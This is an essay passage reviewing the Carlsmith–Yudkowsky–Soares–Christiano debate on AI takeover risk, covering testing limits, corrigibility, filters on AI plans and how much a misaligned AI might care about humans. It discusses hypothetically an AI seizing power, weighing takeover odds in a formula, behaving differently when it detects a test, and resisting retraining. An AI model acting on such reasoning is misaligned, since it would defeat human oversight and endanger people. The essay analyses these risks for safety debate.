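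Carlsmith answers that developers could raise a system's abilities only in settings where it has no opportunity to do serious damage, test it thoroughly at that level, and only then deploy it. The system would then be no more capable in use than it was in testing. Humans, by contrast, acquired contraceptives and freezers without first being tested in this way.

Developers can't safely give a system a real chance to seize power to see what it does, and the system may recognize a fake one. Even if it passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.03 percent, which would mean about 300 failures over a million real opportunities. That is unacceptable if a single failure could be irreversible. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real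 use.

Carlsmith agrees that the standard has to be far higher for AI that could cause a catastrophe. For systems of intermediate ability, he hopes that if a few copies go wrong on strange inputs, the rest will help to contain them. This depends on the copies failing independently. But copies of one model share the same drives, so an input that makes one fail may make many fail.

Experiments can settle part of this dispute, including whether present models resist retraining and whether they behave differently when their input suggests a test. It is harder to test what would happen after a leap in ability. According to one critical response to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute, and this criticism is strongest when applied to their claims about behaviour after the leap. If good behaviour before the leap is not evidence against their view, and nobody can observe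 behaviour after it, then no safe observation could change their minds. They could reduce the problem by saying what they expect to see along the way. But some dangers do arise with little warning, so their view could be true even if it is hard to test.

### Filters and goals

Carlsmith expects that if an AI has long-term goals that are even slightly wrong, and reshapes the world to satisfy them as fully as possible, the result will be roughly worthless by human standards. But he denies that developers need to build such an AI.

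He borrows two terms from Yudkowsky. A *sovereign* AI has values so good that people could let it run the future without any means of stopping it. A *corrigible* AI has imperfect values but follows instructions, accepts correction and doesn't try to take over. A corrigible AI's motives can apply to its actions instead of to outcomes. An honest person, for example, rejects options that involve lying, but doesn't try to minimize the total number of lies in the world or look for the most honest act conceivable.

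Small errors in a motive of this kind do much less damage. Carlsmith illustrates this by comparing recognizing a cat with making the most catlike image possible. An image classifier can sort unfamiliar photographs well even though it uses strange features and makes some mistakes that no person would. But when the classifier is used to find the most catlike image possible, the strange features dominate the result.

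In the earlier example of the garish pictures, training the generator hard to score well on the faulty reward model made nearly all of its pictures garish. If the developer had used the reward model only to throw out low-scoring pictures, one in a thousand would still have been garish.

Carlsmith makes the same point with "schmonesty", an invented value that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. An AI that cares about schmonesty might still refuse every dishonest route to power it encounters. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty usually agree about everyday cases, and neither becomes dangerous in unusual ones.

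An AI's goals can put pressure on the scruples that filter its plans. Many customers will want AIs that work for years toward a result, such as a profitable business. Such an AI will look for effective plans, and some of the most effective may be harmful ones that its scruples happen to permit. AI researchers call this the *nearest unblocked neighbour* problem. Suppose the filter wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent.

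| Harmful plans the AI considers | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

A filter that rejects nearly every harmful plan will still almost certainly let one through if the search is long enough. Carlsmith treats this as perhaps the main problem for corrigibility, and notes that even an AI with perfectly human scruples would face it. He proposes, in part, limiting the search by restricting what the AI can do, so that few harmful plans would succeed.

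Restrictions also change whether a bad plan is worth trying. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that more resources could always satisfy further, and that this is enough to make it want everything. Carlsmith replies that one such preference gives the AI a reason to seize power, which its other motives may outweigh. With staying in its place counted as zero, the value of an attempt is

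chance of success × gain − chance of failure × cost of failure − dislike of the means

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to an AI, failure is worth −5, and its dislike of the means subtracts 0.5 either way. If success is 99 percent certain, the attempt is worth 0.99 − 0.05 − 0.5 = 0.44, and the AI goes ahead. At 90 percent it is worth 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the AI doesn't. A weak ambition is enough only when success is nearly certain. That may be true for a superintelligence, but it need not be for the systems before it, and Carlsmith mostly wants to use those earlier systems to help make later ones safe.

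The main response is that competition and growing ability both work against filters. Customers reward results, and an agent that won't break the law will find it harder to make money than one that will, at least where lawbreaking would go unpunished. If developers can't train a system directly on the tasks they care about most, they may also have to build one with very general skill at achieving its goals.

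Carlsmith grants that the tension is real, but he says that buyers want results over years and that there is little commercial demand for an AI that cares what happens to every galaxy. He adds that buyers want an AI that follows their instructions, including the instruction to obey the law, and that an AI with only short-term aims would still be useful for jobs such as monitoring other AIs. He is unimpressed by the more abstract argument that any agent without one consistent set of goals will lose out to those that have one, because charisma and energy seem to matter far more to people's success than perfect consistency does.

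Commercial pressure favours obedience, but mainly to whoever pays. Social media companies ranked posts by engagement for years, although many users wished they spent less time on the platforms, because the harm fell on the users. Companies will quickly fix a loophole in an AI's scruples if it hurts the AI's owner, but they may not if it hurts strangers and earns money.

Many writers have argued that human values are fragile when an AI maximizes a slightly wrong version of them. Carlsmith observes that nobody has made an equally developed case that corrigibility is fragile, meaning that a slightly wrong filter on an AI's actions would probably lead to a dangerous grab for power. Researchers could study this now on a small scale by training models to avoid certain actions, then having them search harder and harder for ways around the rule and recording when it fails.

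### Caring a little

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the future would be partly good if an AI took control and its drives partly overlapped with human values. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine an AI with one drive a little like curiosity and another a little like a wish to conserve nature. It might spend vast resources on its odd form of inquiry with nobody conscious to enjoy it, and keep a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself. They suggest that people would do something similar if they could, since even keen conservationists might remove parasites that torment their hosts.

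They describe caring about people in the right way as a narrow target and list ways an AI might miss it. It might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. It might count all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. They offer these as illustrations and expect the actual outcome to be stranger.

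They also distinguish an AI that has partly human values from one that has fully human values but gives them little weight. Only the second would serve people properly once its other wishes were satisfied. How much it would give them depends on how quickly those other wishes fill up. Let *w* be the weight it gives to people and *s* the share of resources they receive. If each of its wishes grows more satisfied in strict proportion to resources, the AI puts everything into the heavier one and people get nothing. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of resources instead, the AI maximizes

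(1 − *w*) · log(1 − *s*) + *w* · log(*s*)

and the best choice is *s* = *w*. A weight of one billionth then earns people one billionth of everything.

Christiano thinks a share of that size is a serious possibility. In a 2023 exchange with Soares, he argued that humans care slightly about what other creatures want even when those creatures are powerless, and that an AI might well do the same. Sparing humanity could take a trillionth of the AI's resources or less, so it would have to be almost perfectly indifferent to refuse. He still put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50 percent, and thought a takeover would probably be a mistake even if it killed nobody.

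Soares replied that human kindness is more complicated than Christiano describes. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understand friendship. An AI's concern for people could be mixed with its other values in the same way, and people might hate the improvements it made to them. Christiano answered that ordinary people notice when their help is unwelcome and try something else. Another participant added that anyone unsure how to help can leave the other party alone.

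Another reply in the same discussion applied the idea of a supernormal stimulus to kindness. The commenter suggested that an AI that cared about human-like things would take an exaggerated ideal of a human as its standard. It would then care less about actual people than about that ideal, just as a gull chick responds less to its parent's head than to a striped rod.

The outcome depends on whether the concern is for particular individuals or for a type. Someone who likes chickens in general may not mind a future without any, as another commenter said of himself. But a parent loves a particular child, and few parents would trade that child for a more charming one. In the DNA treatment that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, parents likewise accept new molecules but keep the same child. A drive tied to individuals is much harder to satisfy with a substitute than one tied to a set of features. Developers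 who wanted an AI to spare existing people would therefore need it to care about those people, not merely about humanity as a type.

Nobody knows how likely training is to produce either form of concern. As Christiano understands Yudkowsky's view, human kindness arose from a long list of accidents, including the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict others. Perhaps 5 percent of alien species would share it, on this view, and AIs almost certainly would not. Christiano finds this unconvincing, and a long list of causes does not show that each one was necessary. But humans are a single case, and an AI with a small concern for people might also have other attitudes toward them. One commenter asked why an AI with a trace of kindness shouldn't also have a trace of cruelty. Christiano, who was objecting to the claim that an AI wouldn't care what happens to humans, accepted that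 it might want things for them that they would not want for themselves.

### Survival and the rest of the future

If an AI left humanity one billionth of a billion galaxies, people would have a whole galaxy, with at least a hundred billion stars. Even a trillionth would leave them about a hundred million stars. Everyone alive could flourish while humanity controlled almost none of the future. Christiano could therefore be right about survival even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what happens to nearly all the rest of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares say that confining humanity to such a "terrarium" would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, and they think even that outcome is unlikely.

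| What the AI does | People now alive | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Kills people and fills space with something repetitive | Die | Worthless |
| Spares people and fills the rest with something repetitive | Live | Worthless |
| Kills people and builds a joyful alien civilization | Die | Possibly very good |
| Accepts correction | Live | Undecided |

People disagree about how much better the second row is than the first, and experiments can't settle the disagreement. The second row is far better to those who care mainly about people now alive, but the two are almost equally good to those who think the value of the future grows with the number of good lives in it.

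Soares published his own estimates in 2022 and warned that they were rough and off the cuff. He sorted futures into seven grades, from a strong utopia that achieves at least 95 percent of what is possible down to a future about as bad as physics allows. For a misaligned superintelligence, he expected a middle grade, in which everybody dies and little or no conscious experience remains. He gave the worst grade less than a 0.5 percent chance in every scenario he considered. He was also about 90 percent confident that if people somehow produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1 percent would be conscious. If consciousness were common in such systems, he said he could imagine more cases in which a misaligned AI produced something good.

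These figures are conditional on a misaligned AI being in control and don't measure how likely that is. For comparison, he gave odds for a humanity that somehow never built superintelligence and never met aliens. Those odds imply an 82 percent chance of one of the two highest grades.

Soares rates AIs below evolved aliens because the aliens would have gone through a process much like the one that produced human love and curiosity, while AI training is a different process. Pope, one of the critics, also argues that training differs from evolution. The more he is right, the less human history can show that training will go wrong, but the less reason there is to expect training to produce kindness the way evolution did. Language models can also learn human values from human writing, and Soares's estimates depend heavily on his low expectations for this.

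A future left to humans might not be good either. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that humanity has a better than 80 percent chance of surviving this century, but that if it survives, it should expect to achieve less than 10 percent of the value of the best feasible future. If those figures were exactly 80 and 10 percent, the expected value of the future would be 8 percent of the maximum (0.8 × 0.1). Making survival certain would raise it to 10 percent, while doubling the value of a surviving future would raise it to 16 percent.

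MacAskill's 10 percent doesn't necessarily contradict Soares's 82, because a future can reach the second-highest of Soares's grades and still fall far short of the best one possible. But it raises the question of what to compare an AI's drives with. Carlsmith notes that if slightly different values lead to a worthless future under extreme optimization, the theory should predict the same for humans whose values differ slightly, or for one person at two ages. Hanson's review of the book makes a similar complaint in its title, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* An AI would probably differ from people much more than people differ from each other, so the danger from an AI could still be far greater. How much greater depends on how quickly value falls as drives diverge, which nobody has measured for AIs or for people.
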